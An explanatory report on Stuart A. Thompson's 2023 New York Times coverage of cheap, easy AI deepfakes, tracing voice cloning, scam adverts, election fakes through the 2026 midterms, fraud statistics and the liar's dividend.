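# Stuart A. Thompson's 2023 Reporting on Cheap and Easy Deepfakes

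## What did Stuart A. Thompson report about deepfakes in 2023?

A deepfake is a video, audio recording or image made or altered with artificial intelligence to make it seem that a person said or did something they did not, or that an invented event was real. The word came into general use after November 2017, when amateur face-swap videos first drew wide attention. For some years, making a good deepfake took skill and a lot of computing power. Generative AI, software that learns patterns from many examples and then produces new text, images, sound or video, reduced both requirements. By early 2023, several companies offered such tools to the public.

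Stuart A. Thompson covered the change for the New York Times, where he reports on misinformation and disinformation for the technology desk. He came to the beat from graphics and data work. According to the Times's announcement of his move, which Editor & Publisher carried, he had been graphics director of the Wall Street Journal before building the visual journalism team of the Times's Opinion section.

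The Times published Thompson's main article on deepfakes, *Making Deepfakes Gets Cheaper and Easier Thanks to A.I.* (2023), on 12 March and printed it the next day under the headline "Fake Videos Just Got Easier For Everyone". His central claim was that ordinary consumers could now use many of the tools for making realistic fake video, some of them as phone apps, often for little or no money. Such video once required elaborate software to put one person's face onto another's. The new clips relied on voice clones (synthetic voices, built from recordings of a real person, that can speak any text), lip-syncing (altering the mouth in a real video to match new audio) and persuasive written dialogue.

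A month before Thompson's article, Lajka (2023), in *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy*, reported for the Associated Press on a doctored news clip in which President Biden seemed to attack transgender people. He had really been talking about tanks for Ukraine. Hundreds of thousands of people had viewed the clip. Thompson added a collection of cases from several parts of the internet, which differ a good deal in who made them and how honest the makers were.

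### The examples in the March article

The article opens with a TikTok advert in which the podcaster Joe Rogan and a guest, Andrew Huberman, appear to praise a "libido-boosting" coffee brand for men, though neither had done so. Experts told Thompson that a voice-cloning program had most likely produced Rogan's lines, but they could not say which one. The pictures of Rogan came from an unrelated interview with a professional pool player, and Huberman's remarks came from a real conversation about testosterone, so these parts needed only ordinary editing, not AI.

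Nobody disclosed anything in this case. Mashable's *TikTok removes viral video ad of suspected Joe Rogan AI deepfake* (2023) traced the advert to an account called @mikesmithtrainer, whose other videos showed supposed customers of the same brand, Alpha Grind. TikTok removed the videos and banned the account. Neither Rogan nor the company answered Thompson's requests for comment.

In the advert, Rogan's mouth did not match the words and his voice sounded unnatural in places. Thompson wrote that it was hard to tell whether the clip had convinced TikTok users, because it drew far more attention after people flagged it as an impressive fake. Mashable's figures fit that account. A copy on Twitter passed 5 million views, and Huberman explained in the replies that the conversation had never happened. However, some Twitter users did not realise at first that the clip was fake.

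The fake Biden announcement appeared on 27 February 2023. In it, the president invoked the Selective Service Act and called up 20-year-old men and women to deal with wars over Ukraine and Taiwan. The producers of *Human Events Daily*, the right-wing activist Jack Posobiec's show, wrote the script and made the video with AI. EBU Spotlight's *Video showing Biden ‘announcing’ compulsory military service is AI-generated* traced the footage to a December 2021 speech about the price of insulin. Only the voice and mouth movements were synthetic.

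The first version of the clip was disclosed as fake twice. The Post Millennial, an outlet under the same ownership as the show, posted it with a caption that began "AI imagines what would happen", and Posobiec said on screen afterwards that his producers had designed it. But his explanation came about a minute into the video, as Check Your Fact's *Does This Video Joe Biden Calling For A National Military Draft?* (2023) noted, and his own tweet left it out. Snopes found that he quoted the fake speech in the tweet and promised "a sneak preview of things to come". Another conservative account, The Patriot Oasis, then posted the clip as breaking news with no warning, and by Thompson's count people viewed that tweet more than eight million times.

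So the copies circulated without the disclosure made at the source. In April 2024, the day after Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel, Posobiec posted an altered version of the clip in which the fake Biden spoke of a ground operation in Iran instead of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. EBU Spotlight counted 2.8 million views for that version and noticed an audible join where someone had inserted the new words.

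Thompson took his next case from 4chan, a message board with a reputation for racist and conspiratorial posts. Users there cloned the actor Emma Watson's voice and made a recording of it reading an antisemitic text. The technology section of Vice, which broke the story, identified the text as *Mein Kampf* and found similar clips in voices like those of Rogan and the commentator Ben Shapiro. Only the sound was synthetic. Users on the board made little effort to pass the clips off as real, since one post that gathered many of them also linked to the likely tool, a test version of software from the start-up ElevenLabs. The recordings were meant to offend, and perhaps to show off, more than to persuade anyone that Watson had read the book aloud.

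Two other clips were closer to comedy. Elon Musk, who then owned Twitter, posted a fake, foul-mouthed conversation there between Rogan, the Canadian psychologist Jordan Peterson and Musk himself. Thompson does not name the maker or say whether the post carried a label. Peterson objected to fakes of his voice and called for a mandatory ten-year prison sentence for producing them.

The other clip was a YouTube interview in which Rogan appeared to question the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, about his political scandals. Its creator, whom Thompson also leaves unnamed, had described it as a "fake video", and YouTube left it up because that description gave viewers enough context. Vega reports in *Viral video of Joe Rogan interviewing Justin Trudeau was generated by AI* that the video was a still picture of the two men side by side, with cloned voices discussing topics including the old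 photographs of Trudeau in blackface and the conspiracy theory linking him to Fidel Castro.

Graphika, a firm that studies online influence campaigns, found the only case linked to a state. In late 2022, it saw pro-China accounts sharing videos with invented news anchors, which Thompson called the first known use of the technology in a state-aligned campaign. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* made a slightly narrower claim, that this was the first case the firm itself had observed. The anchors presented for "Wolf News", an outlet that probably did not exist. Graphika's analysts thought they were paid actors until a reverse image search found the same two faces in marketing videos. In one, the man introduced himself as "Mr. Cruise" and said he was an avatar. Both anchors were stock characters from Synthesia, a British company whose subscriptions started at $30 a month.

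These anchors did not imitate real people, so they count as deepfakes only under the broader half of the definition, which covers invented events. They were the most plainly deceptive item in Thompson's collection after the coffee advert, but they flopped. Graphika described two videos with ungrammatical scripts and found that none of the campaign's AI videos had drawn more than 300 views. Thompson's article omits that figure, so a reader who sees the anchors listed with a tweet that had eight million views could easily assume that they had found an audience too.

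### Who was worried, and what "cheapfake" means

Thompson wrote that meme-makers and marketers had made most of the new videos so far. Most of the alarm in the article comes from other people, including two academics he names. Unnamed "disinformation watchdogs" were preparing for a wave of fakes that could deceive viewers or make it harder to know what was true, and unnamed researchers doubted that social media companies could moderate it.

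Britt Paris, an assistant professor of library and information science at Rutgers University, told Thompson that making a deepfake no longer took sophisticated computers and know-how, only a free app. "What's different is that everybody can do it now," she said. Ravit Dotan, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pittsburgh who ran a laboratory on responsible AI, said the country could not wait two years for laws because the damage might be too great by then, and a presidential election was due in 2024.

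Paris also helped to coin the word "cheapfakes", which Thompson used for the new AI clips, saying that researchers sometimes called them that. Paris had earlier defined the term differently. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Paris and Donovan (2019) placed audiovisual fakes on a spectrum. Deepfakes, which use machine learning to "hybridize or generate human bodies and faces", were at one end. Toward the other end, the fakes were less technically sophisticated and more people could make them. Cheap fakes were manipulations that needed only cheap, accessible software or none, such as using Photoshop or lookalikes, speeding up or slowing down footage, and presenting old footage as new.

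The standard example of a cheapfake is a 2019 recording of the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi, which somebody slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. Many Facebook commenters thought she was drunk. MIT's *Slowing down footage* quotes the two researchers calling it a cheapfake because free software and conventional editing were enough to make it. Thompson also gave an example of this older kind of fake, a TikTok video in which Vice President Kamala Harris seemed to say that everyone in hospital with Covid-19 was vaccinated, when she had said "unvaccinated".

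By the 2019 definition, the fake Biden speech is a deepfake, so calling it a cheapfake looks like a mistake, though an understandable one. The older definition combined method (machine learning or not) with ease of use. In 2019 the two matched, and the summary of *Deepfakes and cheap fakes* called the deepfake process the "least publicly accessible" way to make deceptive media. Once a free app could make deepfakes, they no longer matched, and Thompson's usage is based on ease, regardless of method. It would be clearer to keep "cheapfake" for misleading clips made by simple means such as cutting, slowing or relabelling, and to call the AI kind deepfakes however little they cost.

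The choice of words matters because simple tricks set the standard that AI fakes have to beat. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* cites an NPR report that deepfakes were mostly absent from the 2020 presidential election because cheap fakes worked so well. Paris and Donovan had concluded that deepfakes were not a new threat to democracy, since successful deception had never depended on advanced technology. Thompson's article presents Paris only as a source on what had changed.

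### AI voices on TikTok, October 2023

Thompson returned to synthetic voices in October 2023, the same month he wrote about fakes in the Israel-Hamas war. *‘AI Obama’ and fake newscasters* (2023), written with his Times colleague Sapna Maheshwari and also run by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, opens with a TikTok video in which a voice like Barack Obama's defends him against a conspiracy theory about the death of his chef. The tone is darker than in March. Thompson and Maheshwari themselves write that audio fakes had become "a new weapon on the online misinformation battlefield" and threatened to "turbocharge" political disinformation before the 2024 election.

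The evidence came from NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation online. *AI Voice Technology Used to Create Conspiracy Videos on TikTok, at Scale* (Palmer, 2023) described 17 TikTok accounts that had posted about 5,000 videos since June, many of them apparently with AI narration. Together the accounts had 336 million views. Thirteen of them had names or logos resembling those of established news outlets, television shows or well-known TikTok accounts. The accounts spread celebrity rumours and some fabricated claims, including that a Covid vaccine had left the actor Jamie Foxx paralysed and blind. None of the videos that NewsGuard identified as AI-narrated were labelled as such.

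That view total covers every video on the accounts, which typically used an AI voice as a narrator. NewsGuard could recreate one narrator with a ready-made ElevenLabs voice called "Natasha – Valley Girl", which impersonates no public figure. The fake Obama clip did use a clone of a public figure's voice. It had about 50,700 views, or roughly one in every 6,600 of the network's total, while the average video on these accounts had around 67,000. The Times called the fake Obama voice "a convincing fake", but Palmer called it robotic and clearly AI-generated.

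Some viewers believed the rumours. Commenters on the videos about the chef accused Obama of murder, although the Massachusetts medical examiner had ruled the death an accident. These comments cannot show whether the synthetic voice persuaded viewers or whether a human narrator would have been just as convincing. NewsGuard saw no obvious political agenda behind the accounts, but Jack Brewster, an editor there, warned Thompson and Maheshwari that such accounts could build a following on gossip and then move on to more conspiratorial material. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with technology and media companies, added that audio and video may be more memorable than text.

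### Four claims to test

Between them, the two articles make or pass on four claims that later evidence can check:

- **Anyone can now make fakes.** Thompson asserted this himself about consumer tools, and Paris put it more strongly.
- **A wave of deceptive fakes is coming.** In March this was the expectation of unnamed watchdogs. By October the Times was warning of it in its own voice, with the 2024 election in view.
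- **Platforms are not ready.** Thompson reported this as a concern among researchers, and noted that TikTok and Twitter took down some of the clips after the Times had flagged them.
- **Law will be too slow.** The forecast was Dotan's. Thompson's own statement was that federal regulators had been slow to respond so far.

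## How cheap and easy did fakes become, and how did scammers use them?

Thompson claimed that ordinary consumers could make realistic fakes, but this became true of some kinds of fakes sooner than others. Software for cloning a voice, matching lip movements to it and generating a whole scene matured at different times because these are separate technical problems.

### How the tools work

Voice cloning software uses a model trained on recordings of many speakers, so it already captures general patterns of speech, such as how written words correspond to sounds and how one sound runs into the next. To imitate a particular person, it needs only a description of that person's voice, which it can get from a short recording. Older systems were trained on one person's voice alone, so they needed hours of recordings. In one common design, the first part of the software reduces the short recording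 to a list of numbers that captures qualities such as pitch and timbre. The second part combines those numbers with any text the user types to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound should be at each frequency from moment to moment. The third part turns the spectrogram into audio.

Lip-syncing went through a similar change. *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first lip-syncing systems, which used nearly two million frames of Barack Obama's weekly addresses and could animate only Obama. The developers of Wav2Lip, a free program, instead hid the lower half of many different faces in real footage and trained a network to redraw each mouth from the soundtrack. A second network, already trained to detect whether a mouth and a sound belonged together, scored the attempts. After training, the first network could match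 almost any face to almost any audio.

The Joe Rogan coffee advert needed only a voice clone and old footage. Rogan's mouth did not match the words, so the makers had either skipped the lip-syncing or done it badly.

Text-to-image models turn a written description into a picture, and most do it by removing noise. Engineers take millions of captioned pictures, cover each one with more and more random speckle, and train a network to estimate the speckle they added. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure speckle and removes a little at each step, while the user's text steers the result towards the kind of picture that has similar captions. Text-to-video models do the same to many frames together, so that a face or a car looks the same from one moment to the next. Users can make a video of an event without any footage of it, even if the event never happened.

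Face-swapping, the technique behind the first deepfakes, took far more work. NCC Group, a security company, traces the amateur videos of 2017 to a Reddit forum called r/deepfakes, which celebrity pornography soon dominated. Makers typically had to collect hundreds or thousands of pictures of both faces. They then trained a network on them for hours or days, using a computer with a powerful graphics card, and tidied up the result. Voice cloning was also specialist work. Axios (2019) reported that researchers at Dessa, an AI company, had synthesised Rogan's voice and could make it speak any phrase they typed. Less than four years later, someone selling coffee on TikTok could apparently do the same.

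### Could novices do it in 2023?

Britt Paris said in Thompson's March article that "everybody can do it now", and a study by Mehta and colleagues tested that claim directly the following month. They recruited students through a university mailing list and gave them two hours to make a video in which Kevin, a member of the research team, introduces himself and says that the clip is a deepfake. Each student received three hour-long recordings of Kevin and a six-second clip of somebody else speaking the line. The researchers called the students novices because they had no direct expertise in making deepfakes, but all of them had taken at least an introductory course in programming or visual effects, so they were not a random sample of the public. Only 3 of the 39 who finished the first session had ever tried to make a deepfake, and those three had used phone apps for jokes.

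In that first session, the students could use any tool they liked. Nine of the 39 (23.1 percent) made both a fake voice and a fake video and combined them, while twenty made neither. Students who were stuck for ten minutes could ask a researcher for directions. The most common problem was getting code to run on Google Colaboratory, a service that runs programs through a web browser.

For the second session, the researchers chose the tools, Wav2Lip and a free voice-cloning program, and provided tutorials for both. This time 17 of 29 students (58.6 percent) succeeded. Better tools and instructions probably explain most of the improvement, but these students had also already spent two hours on the task, and ten of the original group had not come back.

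In this study, any finished fake counted as a success, however bad it was. Five examiners watched the clips from the first session, knowing they might be fake, and none of the clips convinced them that Kevin had spoken the line. A software detector did a little worse. It classified 53.3 percent of the videos as fake and 26.7 percent as only suspicious, and it passed the remaining fifth. The paper's summary adds the first two figures together and reports that the detector classified 80 percent as fake. One student altered Kevin's lips in an ordinary video editor, without any deepfake tool, and the best of the detector's four algorithms gave the result 7 out of 100, where 100 meant fake.

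The second batch looked better. With the sound off, all five examiners thought the videos were realistic and undistorted, but with it on they still called every one fake. The cloned voice sounded only vaguely like Kevin's, and on close inspection the lips were slightly out of sync. The detector rated all of these videos suspicious. Free software could already produce a passable moving mouth, but the voice was weaker.

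Paris's "everybody" was therefore an exaggeration if it meant people using free, open tools. More than three quarters of a group of computer-literate students failed when they had to find their own tools, even though they could ask for help. But they mostly failed at tasks that a paying customer could leave to a company, such as setting up and debugging code.

### From eleven dollars to a line of text

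In February 2023, before that study came out, Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made a video of himself giving a lecture he had never given. NPR reported it in March, in WHYY's *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake*. ChatGPT wrote the script, a second service cloned his voice from a minute of unrelated talk, and a third animated a single photograph. The video cost him $11 and took eight minutes. His delivery was stiff and his mouth moved oddly, and Mollick said the results were not completely convincing. He was also experienced with AI tools and had his own photograph and voice recording ready to use.

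The voice services improved first. According to the Deccan Herald's reprint of Thompson's March article, ElevenLabs introduced a tool in November 2022 that could learn to copy a voice in seconds. After 4chan users abused it, the company said it would restrict cloning to paid accounts. The users replied that they would build their own version from open-source code, and posted demonstrations that sounded similar. The small fee was therefore a modest obstacle, and people with some technical skill could hope to avoid it.

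Later research supports the claim about effort better than the Kevin study did. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, researchers asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes quickly with easily available online tools. They compared the videos with text and synthetic audio in an experiment with 443 people. The student's deepfakes gave viewers false memories, which is easier than fooling an examiner looking for fakes but more relevant to misinformation.

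By August 2024 the price of a deepfake had not fallen much, because it was already low. Thompson's *How deepfake version of Elon Musk became internet's biggest scammer* reported that one cost "just a few dollars" and took minutes to make. But the quality had improved since Mollick's stiff lecture. The scammers' software could adjust small mouth movements to match a new script, and Thompson thought a casual viewer might not notice. Cloned voices had improved too. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who specialises in exposing fakes, has trouble telling his own voice from a clone of it, according to NOVA's *How AI Deepfakes Are Really Made*.

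On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora, an app that made videos from typed descriptions, so users no longer needed source material. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described the new video model released with it as producing dialogue and sound effects in time with the picture. Thompson wrote about the app for the Times in October with Tiffany Hsu and Steven Lee Myers. According to Tech Digest's summary of their findings, within three days people had used Sora to make convincing scenes of ballot fraud, immigration arrests, crimes and attacks that never happened. Farid told the reporters that he could no longer recognise such videos as fake by looking, though he could have a year earlier.

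The Times also tested which requests Sora would block. Sora blocked graphic violence, famous people who had not given permission, and some political content. But it produced videos of convenience store robberies, home break-ins, bomb explosions, and political rallies with voices resembling those of public figures. It also made videos of children and of dead celebrities, including Martin Luther King Jr. and Michael Jackson. Users needed an invitation but did not have to prove who they were.

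These rules protected living celebrities' faces better than their voices, and they did little to prevent fake events involving people nobody would recognise. For a scammer who wanted Elon Musk's face, it was still easier to use the older method of altering a real interview. Sora mattered more for fabricated news, such as footage of an explosion or a crowd, where it doesn't matter who appears.

OpenAI no longer offers Sora. Its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the closing date for the app and website, less than seven months after the launch, and 24 September for outside developers' access. In October, *Sora UK 2026*, a Gizmodo guide by Gray (2026), listed Sora as gone worldwide. OpenAI closed it largely because of cost. A user could make a video by writing one sentence, but generating it could be expensive for the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI to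 discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the app used a lot of computing power at a time when OpenAI was short of it and wanted to concentrate on business customers.

Google and xAI continued working on video after OpenAI closed Sora, according to a summary of The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. TecStudio's *OpenAI encerra Sora enquanto Kling avança em plano de IPO* (2026) reported in November that Kling, a generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, had increased its revenue and might list in Hong Kong. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, relayed The Information's report that OpenAI was discussing transferring Sora to a start-up that would sell it as a professional film-making tool, though the two sides had not agreed terms. Free programs such as Wav2Lip are less vulnerable to a company's decision to close them, because people who have copied the code can keep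 running it.

### The fake Elon Musk adverts

Steve Beauchamp, an 82-year-old retiree, saw a video in late 2023 in which Musk seemed to endorse an investment with rapid returns. He opened an account with $248. Over several weeks he emptied his retirement account and put in more than $690,000 altogether, all of which he lost. Thompson reported that the scammers had taken a genuine interview, replaced Musk's voice with a clone and altered his mouth to match. Beauchamp told Thompson that he did not know whether AI had produced the words, but he was sure the man in the picture was Musk.

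Thompson described thousands of such videos. He searched Facebook's public advert library for phrases the scammers often used and found hundreds of thousands of adverts, many of them containing deepfakes. On YouTube, scammers labelled recorded fakes as "live". After Donald Trump spoke at a Bitcoin conference in July 2024, dozens of these videos showed a deepfake of Musk promising to double any cryptocurrency that viewers sent him. Some appeared to have hundreds of thousands of viewers, though YouTube said that scammers can inflate those numbers with bots.

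Sensity, a company that sells deepfake detection and so gains when the problem looks large, analysed more than 2,000 deepfakes. It found Musk in nearly a quarter of all the scams since late 2023, and in nearly 90 percent of those about cryptocurrency. Its co-founder, Francesco Cavalli, called this probably the biggest deepfake-driven scam ever. The percentages, which describe the videos Sensity collected, are good evidence that scammers used Musk's likeness more than anyone else's. That is plausible anyway, given his fame as an investor and his interest in cryptocurrency, but the percentages don't measure how many people lost money.

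If a video costs $5, which fits Thompson's "few dollars", Beauchamp's loss alone would pay for 138,000 videos. Even at $1,000 a video, it would pay for 690. The scammers must therefore spend most of their money on things other than production, chiefly adverts and the staff who deal with victims.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes some of that labour. It attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. The scammers move a target from an advert or text message to a private chat, show false profits on a fake trading site, and demand taxes and fees when the victim tries to withdraw money. A deepfake helps with the first step. Its low price is useful mainly because scammers can make new versions for every audience and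 replace any advert that a platform removes.

### What the fraud figures can show

Thompson cited an estimate from the consultancy Deloitte that AI-powered deepfakes would contribute to billions of dollars in fraud losses each year. In 2025, the latest year with official American figures, people reported total losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI. The FBI's annual report for that year was the first with a chapter that breaks down complaints involving AI. There were 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 percent of all reported losses.

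| 2025 complaints to the FBI | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment requests to firms) | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the AI-related losses, which fits the pattern of the Musk adverts. The victims' ages also fit, as people aged 60 and over made 14 percent of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39 percent of the losses, an average of about $112,000 each. Reported losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, came to just over $5 million, a small share of the total, although cloning a grandchild's voice is among the best-known uses of the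 technology.

The FBI's $893 million figure covers any complaint with AI-related information, including those about chatbots that write a scammer's messages, so it is too broad to measure the cost of deepfakes. In investment fraud, the bureau says, criminals often use AI both to fake celebrities and to hold thousands of slightly different conversations, but it does not separate the two. The figure is also too low as a measure of AI in fraud, because victims who never suspect AI will not mention it, and the FBI believes that many do not realise how far AI was involved. Beauchamp was unsure even after he had lost everything. The category is also too new to show a trend.

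The Federal Trade Commission recorded about $16 billion in reported fraud losses for 2025, about 25 percent more than in 2024. Imposters took $3.5 billion of that, but the agency gives no separate figure for scams that used AI. Its data are more useful on how scammers reach people. Quartz (2026) reported that victims lost more than $2.1 billion to scams that began on social media, eight times as much as in 2020, and that losses from Facebook alone exceeded those from text messages and email combined. These totals include scams that used paid adverts or fake profiles, whether or not they involved AI.

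The FTC's and FBI's totals shouldn't be added together because the same loss can appear in both. The FTC's database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The FTC also told Congress that reported losses are only a fraction of the real ones.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) tries to account for losses that victims don't report. It puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, which would support Deloitte's figure of "billions". But both this estimate and the federation's overall estimate of $148.2 billion are about seven times the corresponding FBI figures. The federation seems to have scaled up the FBI's complaint data, assuming that victims of AI-enabled fraud report their losses at the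 same rate as other victims.

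## Did cheap fakes mislead voters and distort news of wars?

A fake Elon Musk advert makes a profit if it convinces one person with savings. Somebody who wants to change an election has to change what thousands of voters do, so a low production cost helps less. Even so, many experts expected fakes to flood the 2024 US presidential election.

Oren Etzioni, an AI expert and emeritus professor at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press in December 2023 that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation", but said he could not prove this and hoped to be wrong. In the report, which Fortune carried, he imagined fake footage of President Biden on the way to hospital, a run on the banks, or bombings that never happened. Days before Slovakia's recent election, AI-generated recordings had already imitated a liberal candidate discussing plans to raise beer prices and rig the vote. People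 shared them as real while fact-checkers scrambled to debunk them.

### The fake Biden robocall

The best-known American case came a month later. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, voters received automated calls in a voice like Biden's. The calls told them to "save your vote for the November election", as if they could not vote in both. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had organised the calls. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, described how he did it in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024).

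Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, at 8:57 on Saturday morning. By 10:13 the magician had sent back two audio versions made with software from ElevenLabs, whose tool 4chan users had abused a year earlier. The fee was $150. On Sunday evening a calling company placed 9,581 calls. The number of people who heard the message is less certain, because Kramer told investigators he had sent it to 5,000 registered Democrats.

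Much of the deception came from a false caller ID, which did not require AI. Kramer wanted to display a New Hampshire number because people there would be more likely to pick up. He chose one belonging to a former state Democratic chair who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false number, which is an offence regardless of the recording's content.

In June 2025, a jury cleared Kramer of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). He admitted organising the calls but said he had wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not cover the primary because the national party had not sanctioned it. They also argued that the message never named Biden, who was not a declared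 candidate there.

Five months later a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from doing anything similar nationwide, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Kramer had not appeared in court, so this was a default judgment and shows little about how a contested case would go. He says he will pay neither the voters nor the fine. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

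The calls may have had no effect on the result. Biden won the primary on write-in votes, and nobody has shown how many Democrats, if any, stayed home because of the message.

### Seventy-eight election deepfakes

In December 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked the predictions against real cases. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, covers every entry in the magazine WIRED's database of known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. Kapoor and Narayanan judged whether the maker of each one had meant to deceive and, for the deceptive cases, estimated the cost of making something similar without AI.

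They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they apparently just wanted better campaign material. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to talk to voters. Journalists in Venezuela used AI avatars to present the news so that the government could not retaliate against a human presenter. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and excluding them leaves 35 deceptive cases out of 74.

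For each deceptive item, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that an actor, a video editor or somebody skilled with Photoshop could have produced an equivalent for a few hundred dollars at most. Kramer paid $150 for the AI version of the robocall, and a human impressionist might not have charged much more. WIRED had mistakenly listed one video in the database as AI when it featured a hired actor.

Cheapfakes were also far more common than AI-generated content. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the US election, found them seven times as often. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Paris and Donovan's 2019 point that deception doesn't need advanced technology still looked right.

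But 78 fakes is a small number for a year of elections worldwide. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that fakes may have been rarer than people feared, or that the database may have missed many. The German Marshall Fund's list, which started in September 2023, has 133. Both lists depend on someone noticing a fake, so the most convincing ones are the most likely to be missing. Outsiders also cannot see most of what circulates in private chats on apps such as WhatsApp. The ratio of cheapfakes to deepfakes has a similar weakness, because it depends on what fact-checkers found and chose to examine.

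Even with a complete list of fakes, we would not know how many people believed one, let alone voted differently because of it. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reached much the same view of the American campaign, partly from an archive of submitted examples. As far as anyone could judge from the limited evidence available, AI was not widely used to deceive voters in the general election.

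*Generative Propaganda* (2025) attributes the scarcity of covert fakes to the risks for their creators. Influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote their own side, because a hidden attack could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations. Kapoor and Narayanan had put more weight on distribution, which AI does not make cheaper. If creators held back because of these risks, they might stop holding back once AI in campaigns seemed normal, and people with no reputation to protect might never have held back at all.

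### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

By the midterm elections of November 2026, AI in campaigns did seem normal. Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads*, reported that by mid-October Wesleyan University researchers had found more than 200 adverts that used AI, backed by more than $137 million of campaign spending. Republican candidates and allied groups had produced over 80 percent of the adverts.

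Most of the $137 million presumably went on showing the adverts rather than on the AI used to make them. It works out at roughly $685,000 an advert, and a convincing deepfake had cost a few dollars two years earlier. The total is a poor measure of deception, because it covers adverts that used AI in very different ways.

In one advert, Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, walks beside the mayor of New York City, Zohran Mamdani, and reminds him, "don't say affordable". Hochul never said this and the walk never took place, but the advert had no disclaimer. In another, from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, an AI version of the Texas Democrat James Talarico reads out social media posts. PolitiFact found that Talarico wrote the posts but never made the video. Other adverts were so cartoonish that few viewers could have mistaken them for footage. According to Axios' *Welcome to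 the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), these included some for a Los Angeles mayoral candidate.

American campaign adverts normally name their sponsor, so viewers can tell that an opponent is talking, whereas Kramer concealed his identity by using somebody else's phone number. But viewers can know who paid for an advert without knowing that its pictures are invented. People can also repost a clip without its context, as they did with the fake Biden draft announcement in 2023. The Hochul advert could therefore deceive people even though its source was known. The spending total excludes covert fakes because nobody declares what they cost.

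The evidence on whether the adverts worked is limited. Before the vote, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that political strategists and experts thought they were effective. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* gives some experimental support for this. It describes a Utah Valley University study in which participants found deepfakes at least as credible as real videos, and the deepfakes shifted their opinions as much. However, Greenwood (2026) reported in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* that consumers were more likely to prefer adverts made by people.

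Neither study measured votes. In an experiment, people watch the clip because a researcher asks them to, but a campaign first has to get voters' attention. People can also dislike an advert but remember its accusation. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that a fake can leave viewers with bad feelings about a politician even when they know it is fake.

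A good test would compare similar voters who did and did not see an AI advert, and then compare that advert with an ordinary attack making the same point. Without such a test, a candidate's win or loss is weak evidence of the adverts' effect. About two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remained open.

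### Real images dismissed as fakes

Three weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Hsu and Thompson (2023) reported in *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* that researchers had found relatively few AI fakes about the war and even fewer convincing ones. Yet people were rejecting genuine pictures, video and audio as AI-generated, a harm that doesn't require a good fake, or even any fake.

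One image showed a charred body, described as a child's. Some social media users called it an AI fake, and the doubts had spread widely by the time several specialists concluded that AI was probably not involved. Users also accused the commentator Ben Shapiro of sharing an AI fake after he shared one of the photographs of dead babies that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had posted. As proof, one post included a screenshot from AI or Not, a software detector, which had labelled the image as AI-generated. The post had more than 21 million views before it came down. AI or Not later changed its verdict to "inconclusive" because the picture had been compressed and altered.

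Fakes actually made with AI got less attention. One image of football fans in Madrid holding up an enormous Palestinian flag had 1.8 million views, less than a tenth as many as the screenshot post, and users spotted the distorted bodies in the crowd. Another image showed a supposed camp for displaced Israelis, but the Israeli flag had two stars instead of one. Some people also claimed that a news conference by the director of a bombed Gaza hospital was AI-generated, although several sources had filmed it from different positions.

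This problem is called the liar's dividend, the advantage somebody gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because fakes are known to exist. Hany Farid, an expert on fakes at Berkeley, told Hsu and Thompson that a few fakes are enough to "poison the well". The term implies that somebody is lying, but many of the people who shared the screenshot may have believed it, and their mistake still helps anyone who wants to discredit the evidence.

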